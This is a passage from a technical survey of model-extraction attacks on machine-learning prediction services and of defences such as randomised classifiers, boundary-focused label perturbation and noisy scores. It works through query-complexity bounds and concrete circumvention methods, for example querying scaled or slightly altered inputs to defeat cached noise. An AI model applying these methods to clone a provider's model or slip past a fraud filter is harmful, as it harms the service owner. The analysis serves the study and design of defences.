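Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared this server with two others on 15 datasets. One used a fixed classifier, and the other added a random number between −1 and 1 to a fixed classifier's score before taking the sign. Attacks based on active learning typically ended with about ten times as much geometric error against the server that redrew its classifier.

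Redrawing the classifier also prevents an attacker from overcoming the noise by scaling up queries. If the server only adds noise to the score, and the boundary passes through the origin, an attacker can multiply every query by a million. The correct label stays the same, but the true score becomes a million times larger, so the noise has almost no effect. When the weights themselves are random, the noise grows in proportion to the query, so scaling doesn't help.

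### Why bisection breaks down

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how far from the decision boundary two efficient attacks send their queries, and found that most queries lay very near it. They then drew 1,000 classifiers for each query from one of the attacks, dimension coupling. On average, close to half of the classifiers gave the wrong label.

Some of the averages were slightly above one half, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that majority voting fails because the attacker can't tell which queries are affected. But the flip rate never exceeds one half when the Gaussian is centred exactly on w, so any excess must come from sampling error or from a Gaussian whose mean differs slightly from the reference classifier. In the idealised model, voting eventually gives the right label for any input off the boundary, but it can take a large number of votes.

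Proposition 1, the general guarantee for majority voting, gives no upper bound on the number of queries here. Its formula depends on the highest flip rate at any input, and at the decision boundary that rate is one half, which makes the formula divide by zero. The lack of a bound doesn't prove that the attack fails.

Algorithms that assume a constant flip rate can fail without warning. Suppose an attacker runs Bayesian bisection with an assumed rate of 0.4. By the formula for the average gain per answer, the probability density at the true direction starts to shrink once the actual rate passes 0.45, which happens within about 0.0013 of the boundary when τ = 0.01. From then on, the search puts more and more probability on wrong directions. Repeating each query until one label leads by five is no safer. When the two labels are equally likely, one of them reaches that lead after 25 queries on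 average, and half the time it is the wrong one.

### Averaging over random queries

Chandrasekaran and colleagues respond with an attack that does not search for the boundary. It needs only a guess τ̂ at the spread, which must be at least 1/√d.

1. The attacker draws m points uniformly from the unit sphere and queries each of them once.
2. The attacker multiplies each point by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a vector v.
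3. If v is at least 1/(12dτ̂) long, the attacker scales it to length one and outputs it as the estimate of w. Otherwise the attack reports failure.

If the true spread is no larger than the guess, the estimate is within ε of w with probability at least 1−δ when

m = (15π)²/ε² · d · max(1, dτ̂²) · log(2d/δ).

With a correct guess, τ replaces τ̂ in this formula.

The proof relies on symmetry. Every point x has a mirror image with the same component along w and the opposite component in every perpendicular direction. The two points are equally likely, lie equally far from the boundary, and have the same flip rate, so their perpendicular contributions cancel on average. The contributions along w don't cancel, because a correct label adds a positive amount, a wrong label subtracts the same amount, and correct labels are more common. The average therefore points along w, apart from random error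 that shrinks as m grows.

This averaging method can fail under bounded noise, but it works here because the flip rate depends only on distance from the boundary.

Noise also shortens v, so the attack uses v's length to detect a guess that is too low. If the guess is high enough, v passes the length test with probability at least 1−δ. If the true spread is at least 20 times the guess, v fails the test, also with probability at least 1−δ. Neither guarantee applies between these two cases. The paper tells the attacker to reduce the guess after a failure, but this appears to be a mistake, because a failure indicates that the guess was too low and should be raised.

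The constant (15π)², about 2,200, makes the attack look much more expensive than it is. A rough calculation, made here and not taken from the paper, shows what the attack typically needs. The average has an expected length of about √(2/(πd(1+dτ²))) along w, and its random perpendicular part has a length of about 1/√m. The error is the ratio of the two, so reaching ε takes about

(π/2) · d · (1+dτ²)/ε² queries.

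For 64 dimensions, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about a million queries, compared with 11 billion in the guarantee at δ = 0.05. It is consistent with the experiments of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who divided the constant by 100 or 1,000 to save queries.

The proof has one gap as a reply to the original defence, because it assumes equal spread in every direction, whereas Alabdulmohsin and colleagues let the training procedure choose a full covariance matrix. For any one drawn classifier, the expected value of label times input lies in the direction of that classifier's weight vector. Over many draws, v therefore approaches the average of the drawn directions, and a Gaussian with unequal spread can tilt that average away from w. The tilt is of order τ², or about 0.0001 for τ = 0.01, so it would matter only to an attacker who wants a very precise clone.

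### What boundary queries are worth

Queries near the boundary are still useful to the attacker under this defence. Each answer gives almost no information about which side of the boundary the query is on, but the share of positive answers changes fastest with position there, which helps the attacker locate the boundary.

Suppose τ = 0.01 and the attacker sends the same query many times. If 54% of the answers are positive, the query lies about 0.001 from the boundary on the positive side, because Φ(0.1) is about 0.54. The noise lets the attacker estimate this distance, whereas repeating the query without noise would reveal only which side of the boundary it is on.

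Fisher information makes this precise by measuring how sharply the answer probabilities respond to a small change in an unknown quantity. Its inverse gives the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. The calculation below is also this report's own, and it assumes that the attacker knows the noise model and τ.

For a query x of length one, let z = ⟨w,x⟩/τ, and let u be a direction perpendicular to w. One label carries information

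φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1−Φ(z))) · ⟨u,x⟩²/τ²

about a shift of w along u, where φ is the height of the normal curve. The first factor peaks at z = 0, where it equals 2/π. The second is largest when x has no component along w, which again puts the query on the boundary. Boundary queries are therefore the most informative of all.

The attacker can use them as follows. An ordinary noise-tolerant search supplies a rough estimate of w, and the attacker picks d−1 perpendicular axes at right angles to it. Sending each axis as a query k times gives a share of positive answers, and hence the component of w along that axis, with a standard error of √(π/2)·τ/√k. Adding up the squared errors over all axes and setting the total equal to ε² gives

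m ≈ (π/2) · (d−1)² · τ²/ε² queries.

The rough estimate does not have to be very accurate, because a query at distance τ from the boundary still provides 69% of the maximum information, although this falls to 2% at a distance of 3τ.

The formula is also close to a lower limit. No query is more informative than one on the boundary, and spreading the queries evenly over the axes minimises the total error. The van Trees inequality, which extends this kind of bound to adaptive queries and biased estimates, implies that no attack can do substantially better on average once ε is small, so choosing queries more cleverly cannot restore logarithmic growth in their number.

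Averaging needs about 1 + 1/(dτ²) times as many queries as this attack. If τ is at least 1/√d, averaging needs at most about twice as many, and it is simpler. If τ is much smaller, this attack needs far fewer queries because it stays near the boundary. The table compares the two methods for 64 dimensions and τ = 0.01, where the ratio is about 160. The guarantee uses δ = 0.05.

| Error ε | Exact labels, two-dimensional searches | Boundary queries, noise model known | Averaging, typical | Averaging, guaranteed |
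|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 567 | 6,200 | 1 million | 11 billion |
| 0.001 | 756 | 620,000 | 100 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.0001 | 945 | 62 million | 10 billion | 110 trillion |

The count for boundary queries leaves out the initial search, which matters only when ε is large.

For the same number of errors seen by users, this is a much stronger defence than flipping labels at a constant rate. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) argue that defences should be compared only at the same level of utility loss, and find that independent noise protects poorly while perturbations that depend on the query can protect well. In the example above, the server gives a wrong label for about 2.5% of random points on the sphere. Flipping labels at a constant rate of 2.5% would raise the minimum number of queries by a factor of only 1.2, whereas redrawing the classifier raises it by a factor of about 66,000 at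 ε = 0.0001.

The protection disappears at low precision. A clone at geometric error 0.08 disagrees with the target on about 2.5% of random points, about as often as the server's own answers do. At that error, the boundary formula gives only about 100 queries, fewer than the initial search needs. The same holds for other small values of τ, because more noise makes both the clone and the service worse. The defence is useful against an attacker who needs the exact boundary, perhaps to find inputs that just get past a fraud filter, but it does little against one who wants a free substitute for the service.

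### How the exponent depends on the noise

The randomised classifier is one case of a general theory. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak, 2008) studies a threshold on a line and assumes that the flip rate at a small distance t from the threshold is ½ minus a quantity proportional to t^(κ−1). A larger κ means that labels become reliable more gradually with distance from the threshold. At κ = 1 the noise is bounded, meaning that the flip rate stays at least a fixed amount below ½. At κ = 2 the flip rate rises linearly to ½ at the threshold, as it does for the randomised classifier. Above 2 the flip rate is nearly flat around the threshold, so the labels are almost random over a wide region.

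Castro and Nowak measure error by excess risk, the extra chance of mispredicting a noisy label. When κ > 1, an active learner's best possible excess risk after n labels shrinks as n^(−κ/(2κ−2)), up to a logarithmic factor. For a passive learner, whose queries don't depend on earlier answers, it shrinks as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). At κ = 1, an active learner's excess risk falls exponentially.

Excess risk is too weak a measure for extraction, because mistakes close to the threshold add little to it when the labels there are nearly random. It scales as the distance between the true and estimated thresholds raised to the power κ. The following table converts the rates into the number of queries needed to get within distance ε of the true threshold, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the polynomial entries.

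| κ | Flip rate at small distance t | Active learner | Passive learner | Effect of tenfold precision on the active learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below a fixed limit | log(1/ε) | 1/ε | Adds a fixed number of queries |
| 1.5 | ½ − c√t | 1/ε | 1/ε² | 10 times as many |
| 2 | ½ − ct | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ | 100 times as many |
| 3 | ½ − ct² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ | 10,000 times as many |

The entries for κ > 1 extend the earlier coin-toss argument. At distance ε from the threshold, the right label has an advantage of about ε^(κ−1), so detecting it takes on the order of 1/ε^(2κ−2) answers. A passive learner needs 1/ε times as many because only a fraction ε of its queries fall that close to the threshold.

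To show that an active learner can reach this rate, Castro and Nowak restrict its queries to a grid with spacing proportional to the desired accuracy. If no grid point is too close to the threshold, the flip rate at every grid point stays below a limit that is less than one half, so a method for bounded noise works. The limit moves closer to one half as the grid gets finer, which makes the number of queries grow polynomially. Since a grid point might fall almost exactly on the threshold, the learner searches three slightly shifted grids, at most one of which can be badly placed, and accepts an answer on which two agree.

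The averaging attack needs a number of queries that grows as 1/ε², not the 1/ε³ of the passive bound, even though it queries random points. It needs fewer because it uses the symmetry of the noise to learn from distant queries too, whereas the passive bound has to cover noise about which the learner knows little except its behaviour near the threshold. A provider could try to break this symmetry by flipping labels unevenly among distant inputs, which would bias the average. But this would cause more errors on the clear-cut inputs that ordinary users send, and it wouldn't affect an attacker who works near the boundary.

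*Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2014) proves that, for halfspaces in d dimensions, even a learner that can make up its own query points needs at least on the order of d/ε^(2κ−2) labels in the worst case. At κ = 2 this is d/ε². The bound treats the steepness of the flip-rate curve as a constant. The boundary formula above shows how the number of labels depends on τ for one defence, and it also has order d/ε² when τ = 1/√d.

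Wang and Singh also show that the attacker need not know κ. Their algorithm divides a fixed budget of labels evenly among a series of rounds. In each round it draws random points, queries only those in a band around its current guess at the boundary, and chooses the nearby classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. It then narrows the band by a fixed ratio. For points drawn uniformly from a ball, the algorithm achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. But finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can be very hard in high dimensions, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues note for noisy classification in general. The attacker must also set the budget in advance, and Wang and Singh leave open whether a similar method can aim for a chosen accuracy instead.

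With curved boundaries, the number of queries can grow polynomially in 1/ε even without noise. Castro and Nowak consider boundaries with smoothness α, roughly the number of derivatives they have. Converted in the same way, their rates give about 1/ε^(2κ−2+(d−1)/α) queries. With three inputs and α = 2, that is 1/ε under bounded noise and 1/ε³ at κ = 2. Boundary noise therefore speeds up growth that is already polynomial, instead of turning logarithmic growth into polynomial growth.

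For such flexible models, choosing queries is also less certain to help. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) shows that the benefit depends on exactly how the noise condition is defined. Under one definition, with data spread fairly evenly over the input space, no active learner improves on the best passive rate by more than a constant factor.

### Perturbing only the answers near the boundary

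*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) proposes a protective layer that any provider of a two-class model can add to its output. The provider chooses a distance Δ, and the layer randomises only the answers to queries within Δ of the decision boundary.

Since the boundary of a complicated model has no simple formula, the layer tests each query by moving it a distance Δ up and down along each of the d input axes. If the model's label changes at any of these 2d points, the query counts as sensitive. For a model with 64 inputs, this can take 128 extra evaluations per query.

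The layer then flips the label of a sensitive query with probability

ρ = ½ − √(e^(2b)−1)/(2+2e^b),

where b is a privacy budget that the provider chooses (the paper calls it ε). The flip rate is about 16% for b = 1, 39% for b = 0.1 and 46% for b = 0.01. It is the same everywhere in the sensitive zone.

The formula comes from a guarantee called *boundary differential privacy*. For any two sensitive queries, given their perturbed answers, the odds that the true labels match rather than differ must lie between e^(−b) and e^b. With b = 0.1, even if the two answers match, the true labels are at most about 1.1 times as likely to match as to differ. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot locate the boundary more precisely than the zone "no matter how many queries" they send.

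That conclusion is stronger than the definition supports, because the definition limits what two answers reveal, but an attacker can combine thousands. To prevent this, the layer stores each answer and returns it again if the same input is repeated. But if the attacker changes the input's last decimal place, the layer randomizes the answer again. At b = 0.1, a majority vote over 101 distinct points that are close together on the same side of the boundary is wrong only about 1% of the time.

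This is the κ = 1 case in Castro and Nowak's terms, because the flip rate in the zone is high but constant and stays below one half. For an attacker who queries neighbouring points instead of repeating the same one, the number of queries should therefore still grow logarithmically, multiplied by about 28 at b = 0.1 if the search is as efficient as possible. This holds as long as the inputs can be changed in fine enough steps.

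Setting b to zero would make every answer in the zone a coin toss. This would defeat majority voting, but the attacker could still extract the model because the zone has a sharp edge. Neighbouring queries always receive the same label outside the zone, whereas ten neighbouring queries inside it would all receive the same label only about once in 500 trials. The attacker can therefore find the edge by bisection, using roughly ten queries per step. For a linear model, the edge is parallel to the decision boundary, so finding it reveals w.

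A later version of the work, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, removes this weakness at least in part. It extends the layer to models with many classes and adds a variant without a fixed zone. The variant perturbs answers everywhere but adds most of the noise near the boundary, so there is no sharp edge to find. As a result, some queries far from the boundary also receive wrong answers.

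Experiments also provide evidence against relying on this family of defences. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, developed an adaptive attack that floods a service with queries and needs no prior knowledge of the model's parameters. They found that services remained vulnerable to extraction despite protections such as differential privacy and query monitoring.

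## Theory: errors that stay the same when a query is repeated

Majority voting works only if the server draws new noise for every answer. A server can make its errors repeat by storing its answers and reusing them. It can also do this without storage by feeding the input and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, a fixed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key, and flipping the label if the result falls below a cut-off.

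When repeating a query always returns the same answer, the majority is wrong with probability ρ however many votes there are, so the guarantee Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove for voting no longer applies. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues point out in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997) that any algorithm that copes with persistent errors also copes with fresh ones. It only has to keep the first answer to each query and ignore the rest. The reverse doesn't hold, because an algorithm designed for fresh errors may rely on getting different answers to the same query, which show that one of them is wrong.

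Errors that stay the same when a query is repeated barely increase the number of queries an attacker needs if the attacker can find other inputs with the same true label. Otherwise, these errors can limit the clone's accuracy no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

### Different inputs with the same label

For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, x and 2x always have the same true label, because doubling x doubles its inner product with w without changing the sign. The server treats them as different inputs, so it decides separately whether to flip each label. Instead of sending x 17 times, an attacker can send x, 2x, 4x and so on, and take the majority label as before. Doubling is also exact in floating-point arithmetic, because it changes only the exponent. The usual 64-bit format has about 2,000 possible exponents, so the attacker is unlikely to run out.

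Querying x and 2x also repairs the test for the flip rate, because the two answers disagree with probability 2ρ(1−ρ), just as two answers to x did when the noise was drawn anew for each query. Bayesian bisection hardly needs this change because it almost never repeats a query, so each answer already has its own noise. The averaging attack on randomised classifiers queries each random point only once, so storing the answers does not hinder it either.

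A provider could defeat doubling by scaling every input to length one before deciding whether to flip the label. Doubling also fails if the boundary doesn't pass through the origin, since x and 2x may lie on opposite sides of it. Treating the offset as the weight on an extra input doesn't help, because (x, z) and (2x, 2z) both correspond to the real input x/z.

In either case the attacker can query nearby inputs instead. If x is at distance t from the boundary, every point less than t away from x has the same true label as x, whether the boundary is straight or curved. Changing a late decimal place of x is enough to get a new draw of the noise, which is how an attacker gets around the stored answers in BDPL.

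### When the neighbours run out

An attacker has few neighbouring inputs to query when inputs are discrete, and fewest near the boundary. Suppose the target is a threshold on a line, but the service accepts only inputs in steps of a fixed size. It flips each grid point's label independently with probability ρ, and repeating a query returns the same label. Two thresholds k steps apart differ in the true labels of only k grid points, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/(1−2ρ)² noisy labels. Even an attacker who queries the whole grid can therefore locate the threshold only to within roughly that many steps, which is about 3 at ρ = 0.2 and 25 at ρ = 0.4.

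A provider that makes neighbours share their errors, hoping to create the same limit for continuous inputs, can help the attacker instead. For example, the server could divide the line into cells of width c and flip either all the labels in a cell or none of them. The true label changes inside only one cell, so only that cell's two ends receive different labels, whether or not the server flips it. The attacker finds the right neighbourhood with a noise-tolerant search over cells, tests both ends of the cells nearby, and then bisects the cell whose ends differ. Every answer inside that cell has the same error, so the bisection needs no votes.

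To close the gap, the server has to compute both the label and the noise from the rounded input. This makes the inputs discrete, so the attacker can locate the decision boundary only to within a few cells, but ordinary users get wrong answers when rounding moves their inputs across the boundary.

### Correcting errors through the structure of the target

Learning theorists studied persistent errors long before anyone sold predictions. In *Exact Identification of Read-once Formulas Using Fixed Points of Amplification Functions*, Goldman, Kearns and Schapire (1992) used persistent errors so that a learner could not remove noise by repeating queries, a method they considered uninteresting. They mainly study how to learn formulas built from negations and gates that output the majority of three inputs. Each of n yes-or-no variables appears at most once, and no variable passes through more than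 h gates on its way to the output.

The learner sends uniformly random inputs. To test whether a variable matters, it measures how often the formula outputs 1 on the inputs where that variable is 1. If the variable is irrelevant, this share is one half. A variable that passes through t gates moves the share up or down by (½)^(t+1), so the learner can also work out the variable's depth from the size of the shift. Similar measurements on groups of three variables show which ones enter the same gate.

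Flipping the labels at rate ρ multiplies each shift by 1−2ρ, so the learner needs on the order of 4^h/(1−2ρ)² · log(n/δ) queries to recover the formula exactly. This is the same dependence on ρ as for voting. The persistence of the errors does no harm because a random input almost never recurs when n is large. Errors placed by an adversary do more damage because they can all push one measurement in the same direction. The method tolerates them only up to a rate of order 2^(−h).

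Ron and Rubinfeld's *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata* (1995) handles any fixed rate of random persistent errors below one half. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to its final state. Two strings that lead to the same state have the same true label, and still do if the same symbols are added to the end of both. Such strings provide redundancy, as x and 2x do for a halfspace, but the learner first has to work out which strings lead to the same state. The guarantee is for accuracy on uniformly random strings and requires the errors to be independent.

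When errors are not independent, a few in the right places can greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose a target is positive only when an input has all of certain required features, out of n possible ones. With exact answers, the attacker can learn the target in n queries by starting from an input with every feature and removing one feature at a time to see whether the label changes.

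Angluin and colleagues consider a server that refuses to answer some queries, and an adversary chooses which ones. Suppose n is 20, the target requires 17 of the features, and the server replies "don't know" to every input that lacks two features or fewer, which is 211 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. Of the 1,140 inputs that lack exactly three features, only one is positive, and every input that lacks more is negative. In the worst case, the learner needs at least 1,139 queries in addition to those the server refuses, compared with 20 in total without refusals. This is true even though the clone may label the 211 refused inputs in any way. Wrong answers are at least as harmful as refusals, because a learner can replace a refusal with a guess.

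Angluin and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs at most nℓ + n + 1 queries for this kind of target, where ℓ is the number of refusals it meets. Each refusal therefore raises this limit by n. If the refusals are random, an adversary can't concentrate them in this way. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) studies that case, with persistent refusals decided by coin flips, for targets that combine several such lists of required features.

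For richer targets, such as finite automata and decision trees, the algorithms that tolerate maliciously placed wrong answers also need a way to check a complete model. The learner submits the model and receives either confirmation or an input on which the model is wrong, and this reply must always be correct. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial prediction service that offers such checks. An attacker can instead compare its model's answers with the service's on random inputs, but the service's answers may be wrong there too.

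Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997, *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*) allow wrong answers only near the boundary and assume that typical inputs lie elsewhere. They show how to learn the intersection of two arbitrary halfspaces under these conditions. The second assumption makes the problem manageable because a clone can be accurate on typical inputs without knowing exactly where the boundary lies.

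### A server that answers from a slightly different model

In the extreme case of persistent error, a provider can answer every query from another model g that is close to the target f\*. The answers never contradict one another, so the attacker extracts g as efficiently as if there were no defence. The clone then differs from f\* wherever g does.

Wang and colleagues compare this strategy with random flips in their Theorem 7. The target is a linear classifier with its boundary through the origin, and the inputs lie in the cube [0,1]^d. The attacker sends n random inputs all at once, drawn from the same distribution as those of ordinary users, and must output a classifier of the same kind. Error is the share of inputs on which clone and target disagree. Wang and colleagues consider the best attacker and the worst target for three servers:

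- With no defence, the error is of order 1/n.
- If the server flips labels independently with a probability U that stays below one half, the error is still of order 1/n.
- If the server adds a constant to the score, which shifts the boundary and changes a share U of the labels, the error is of order U. This holds whenever U is at least of order 1/n.

The 1/n rates arise because the attacker is restricted to random queries sent in one batch. Attackers who choose each query after seeing the previous answers do far better against the first two servers, as the bisection results show, but even they can't detect a difference between g and f\* that never appears in the answers.

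The floor in the third case is a worst-case result, so it need not apply to every target. The worst targets give nearly all inputs the same label. In two dimensions, for example, one target might be positive except in a thin wedge along one side of the square, and another might be positive except in a thin wedge along a different side. A small shift can make both servers answer "positive" everywhere, and then no attacker can tell the two targets apart.

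If the boundary runs through the middle of the square, the shift only moves it sideways. An attacker who knows that the true boundary passes through the origin can fit a line with an offset, then discard the offset and recover the target. The defence works better for classifiers that have their own offsets, because the attacker then can't tell which part of the offset the defence added.

Even when the floor is real, ordinary users suffer the same error. If the shift changes 2% of the labels, paying customers and users of the clone both get 2% wrong answers, so the clone is a perfect substitute for the service. However, a provider that also uses f\* internally, for instance to make its own lending decisions, gains something because outsiders can never see that model exactly.

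The shift also has an advantage over random flips with the same utility loss. An attacker can average out random flips and build a clone more accurate than the service, but a copy of the shifted model is no better than what customers already get.

### Errors with no assumed structure

Now suppose the attacker knows only that the errors are fairly rare. Let ν be the share of the server's answers that the best model in the attacker's class gets wrong, on inputs from some fixed distribution. The attacker wants a clone that gets at most a share ν+ε wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote general bounds for this problem in terms of the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of models is. For halfspaces through the origin, d equals the number of input features.

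A passive learner needs on the order of d(ν+ε)/ε² randomly chosen inputs with labels, while an active learner can succeed with about dθν²/ε² labels. Both formulas omit logarithmic factors. The active formula also omits a term that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, which is the only term left when ν is zero.

The *disagreement coefficient* θ measures how well the learner can narrow down where to ask. For each r, it considers all the models that differ from the best one on at most a share r of inputs, and the share of inputs on which at least two of these models disagree. θ is the largest ratio of that disagreement share to r. For a threshold on a uniform line, these models have thresholds within r of the best one on either side, so they disagree over a stretch of length 2r and θ is 2. For halfspaces through the origin and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, θ is about √(2πd),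 or 20 when d is 64.

The table gives the number of labels per dimension for ν = 0.05, without the omitted factors.

| Excess error ε | Passive learner | Active learner, θ = 2 | Active learner, θ = 20 | Active lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 50 | 500 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 51,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

At ε = 0.01, choosing the queries reduces their number by a factor of 12 when θ is 2 and hardly at all when θ is 20. In general, the guarantee for active learning is better than the passive one only if ν is well below 1/θ. The last column shows dν²/ε², the fewest queries that any active learner needs for some distributions. Once ε is smaller than ν, every column grows as 1/ε².

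A simple example explains both kinds of growth. Suppose the server labels a share 2ν of the inputs almost at random, with one class more likely than the other by about ε/ν. To remove the last ε of excess error, the learner must find the more likely class at roughly d separate places, which takes on the order of (ν/ε)² answers per place. An active learner sends all its queries to these places, for a total of about dν²/ε². Only a share 2ν of a passive learner's random inputs fall there, so it needs about 1/ν times as many queries.

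For model extraction, these bounds also guarantee less than they seem to, because they count disagreements with the server's answers, which may themselves differ from the target on a share ν of inputs. A clone that meets the goal can therefore disagree with the target on as much as 2ν+ε of inputs, which is 11% for ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

### Inventing inputs when the errors are arbitrary

An attacker who settles for a slightly less accurate clone can avoid growth of order 1/ε². Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, including boundaries that miss the origin. They write opt for the error of the best halfspace, which is ν for this class, and aim for an error of at most a constant times opt+ε. With invented inputs, their algorithm needs about

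min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε) queries,

where p is the share of inputs in the rarer class and polylog stands for a power of the logarithm. This holds for every way of labelling the inputs, including one that repeats the same errors forever.

The first term counts the random queries needed to estimate p, which must be numerous enough for members of the rare class to appear. If p is smaller than about ε, the algorithm can stop and give every input the common label. Otherwise it tries a series of guesses at the distance between the boundary and the origin. For each guess, it finds a rough direction for w and then improves it in rounds of about d queries. Each round reduces the upper bound on the angle between the estimate and w by a constant factor. Finally, the algorithm compares the resulting classifiers and picks a good one.

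A learner who has to choose from a pool of random points can't do this. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that with m points in the pool, reaching an error of p/2 takes at least about d/(p·log m) queries, even if every label is correct. Random points in high dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so finding one member of the rare class barely helps the learner locate the next. The learner needs about d of them before their average is a useful estimate of the direction of w, and finding each one takes about 1/p queries. An attacker who invents inputs needs that 1/p search only once. A pool would have to contain exponentially many points to offer a similar advantage.

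The constant in front of opt strongly affects the quality of the clone. If opt is 5% and the constant is 3, the guarantee allows an error of 15% however small ε is. The number of queries grows slowly, but once ε falls below opt, the extra queries add almost no accuracy. If the attacker insists on opt+ε instead, the algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite face lower bounds that grow as d to a power of 1/ε.

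### Questions about many labels at once

More informative queries can sometimes restore logarithmic growth without an assumption about the distribution of inputs. Earlier researchers let the learner ask whether a group of examples contains any positive label, but even a little noise makes the answer unreliable. If the server flips 10% of labels, a group of 50 negative examples appears to contain at least one positive more than 99% of the time.

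*Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) replaces queries for individual labels with questions about totals, called *threshold statistical queries*. For example, if noise alone would produce about 5 positive labels in a pool of 50, the learner can ask whether at least 10 are positive. More generally, the learner assigns a number to each pair of example and label, and asks whether the sum over the pool reaches a chosen value. The labels in the pool stay the same when a query is repeated.

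Under bounded noise with flip rates up to η, their algorithm labels any sufficiently large pool with an error of at most η+ε, using about d³·log³(1/ε) such queries. Ordinary label queries can't achieve logarithmic growth in 1/ε on arbitrary pools. For arbitrary errors, however, Kontonis and colleagues prove that reaching opt+ε takes at least about 1/ε of these stronger queries, even for models that label a single input positive and everything else negative. About d·log(1/ε) of them suffice to reach an error of a constant times opt, but the algorithm needs exponential computing time.

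An ordinary prediction service doesn't answer questions about totals. To learn how many of 50 inputs are positive, an attacker has to buy 50 labels or estimate the total from a random sample of them, and so loses the savings that come from asking for totals directly.

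## Theory: noisy confidence scores

Many services return scores instead of labels. With exact scores, an attacker can solve for a linear model after d+1 queries, however accurate the clone must be. If the server adds independent noise to each score, the number of queries grows as 1/ε², unless the attacker can send very large inputs. The same extra factor appears for more complicated target functions. Noise that is correlated across answers can hinder the attacker more, although the known results assume that the attacker sends all the queries at once.

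### Least squares

Suppose the server returns w·x + b plus fresh noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Solving d+1 equations now gives only estimates of w and b, because the noise makes each equation slightly wrong. The attacker therefore collects more equations than unknowns and uses least squares, which picks the w and b that minimise the sum of squared differences between the predicted and returned scores.

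The cost is easy to work out for standardised inputs, whose features have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated. Leave out the offset b for now, and let the attacker set every feature to +1 or −1, arranged so that any two features agree on exactly half of the n inputs. The least-squares estimate of the weight w_j is then the average, over all n answers, of the score times the j-th feature. The other weights cancel, and the noise leaves an error with variance σ²/n. There are d weights, so the expected squared distance between the estimate and w is dσ²/n. Setting this equal to ε² gives

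n = dσ²/ε² queries.

For d = 64, σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the attacker needs 1,600 queries, compared with 65 for exact scores (64 weights and the offset). If w has length one, the scores have a standard deviation of one, and the noise is about 5% of that. The clone's scores are typically off by 0.01, a fifth of the typical error in the service's own answers.

Random inputs are nearly as good. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the expected squared error for Gaussian inputs as σ²d/(n−d−1), so the attacker needs 1,665 queries in this example. He also proves that no method can guarantee an error below σ²d/(n−d+1), whatever distribution the random inputs come from. Any method therefore needs at least 1,663 queries to guarantee the same error, so a better way of analysing the answers could save at most two.

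Least squares averages out the noise without repeating any query, because every answer depends on all the weights. Some attacks repeat queries instead. The one in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) sends each of d+1 independent inputs many times, averages the answers and solves the resulting equations. This works as well as least squares if the inputs are well chosen, but if they are random, some combinations of weights may hardly affect any of the d+1 scores. The small errors left after averaging then become large errors in those weights. In Mourtada's formula, the error grows without limit as the number of distinct inputs falls towards the number of unknowns. Repetition also fails if the server stores its answers and returns the same one each time, which doesn't affect least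 squares on distinct inputs.

As a defence, Li and colleagues propose sorting queries into random groups and varying the noise level unpredictably between groups. Varying the level is not enough by itself, because independent errors with mean zero still average out when some are larger than others, as long as their size is bounded.

### Why choosing queries helps less than it does with labels

Choosing each query based on earlier answers reduces the number of queries needed from a power of 1/ε to a logarithm when labels flip independently, but not when scores are noisy. In an appendix, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that active learning can improve the constant in regression but not the rate. They cite *Active Regression by Stratification* (2014), where excess squared error shrinks as 1/n in the number of queries n for both active and passive learners. Reducing that error to ε² therefore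 takes on the order of 1/ε² queries either way.

The difference comes from how well a single answer can distinguish two nearly identical models. Two thresholds a distance ε apart give opposite labels to every point between them, so a query there returns "positive" with probability ρ under one threshold and 1−ρ under the other, however small ε is. But two weight vectors a distance ε apart give scores that differ by at most ε times the length of the input. As ε shrinks, this gap becomes small relative to the noise at every input the attacker could choose.

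The best inputs also don't depend on w. A noisy score carries information about w only in the direction of x, in an amount equal to the squared length of x divided by σ². Earlier answers can't change that, so the attacker may as well write out the whole list of queries in advance. For inputs of length R, the best list spreads them evenly over all directions and needs

n = d²σ²/(R²ε²) queries.

Standardised inputs have length √d, which gives the earlier formula.

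Choosing queries can still lower the constant when the noise is larger for some inputs than for others, or when the attacker is limited to realistic inputs whose features are strongly correlated. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) proves that when most of the weights are zero, choosing measurements adaptively generally has only a minimal advantage over fixing them in advance, even though an adaptive attacker could first look for the nonzero weights and then concentrate on them.

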